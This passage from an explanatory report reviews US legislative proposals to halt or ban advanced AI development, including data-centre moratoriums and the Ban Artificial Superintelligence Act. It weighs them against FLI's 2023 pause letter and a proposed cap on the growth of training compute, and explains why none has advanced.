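Two other bills would stop development outright. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed strong safeguards, and cited the 2023 letter in support. Their proposal would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. By then more than 100 American communities had imposed their own moratoriums on data centres, mostly because of local feeling about the sites, and twelve states were considering them.

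A halt on construction would restrict the supply of computing power, not its use. Developers could still train larger models by running existing chips for longer or by diverting chips from customers. Once those options ran out, growth would have to come from better methods. The halt would therefore slow training gradually, as a growth cap does, but nobody could predict the rate.

Sanders and Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules for reviewing models, whereas FLI's letter set no condition for resuming. It would also ban superintelligence permanently and require the United States to seek international agreements to do the same. A company that broke the law could lose its right to exist, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

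The ban may cover more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as the start of an "AGI era", so a court might find that the law prohibited products already on sale.

Neither bill has passed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect the ban, Kennedy's bill or a third safety bill to advance. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

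### A letter without a mechanism and a formula without backers

FLI's letter calling for a pause drew tens of thousands of signatures and worldwide coverage, but it gave legislators no threshold in FLOP, no agency to enforce the halt and no text to vote on. A legislator persuaded by the letter in April 2023 could have done more with FLI's separate proposals on audits and liability than with the pause itself.

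The lack of legislative text was a serious handicap in 2023, but it can't be the main reason now. Sanders and his colleagues have since supplied that text, including penalties and a condition for ending the halt, and their bills have not advanced. The president's opposition, fear of China, the money at stake and Congress's struggle to pass much weaker rules still block them.

The growth cap had the opposite problem. No organisation with staff, money or members demanded a yearly cap, so officials never had to reject one. Nardo wrote a formula that could have gone into a bill almost unchanged, but published it on a specialist forum as its only author. OpenAI had suggested limiting compute growth but did not campaign for it. FLI's letter quoted that suggestion and asked for a six-month pause instead. Christiano mentioned the idea in one sentence.

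This makes it hard to know how the cap would have fared against the other obstacles. It would have faced the same objections about China and verification as the six-month pause, but for much longer, and investors would have disliked it more. It might also have appealed to researchers who wanted progress "somewhat slower" and to the voters who told CBS News they wanted to slow AI without stopping it. As of early December 2026, no known law or bill in any country sets a yearly rate for the growth of training compute.
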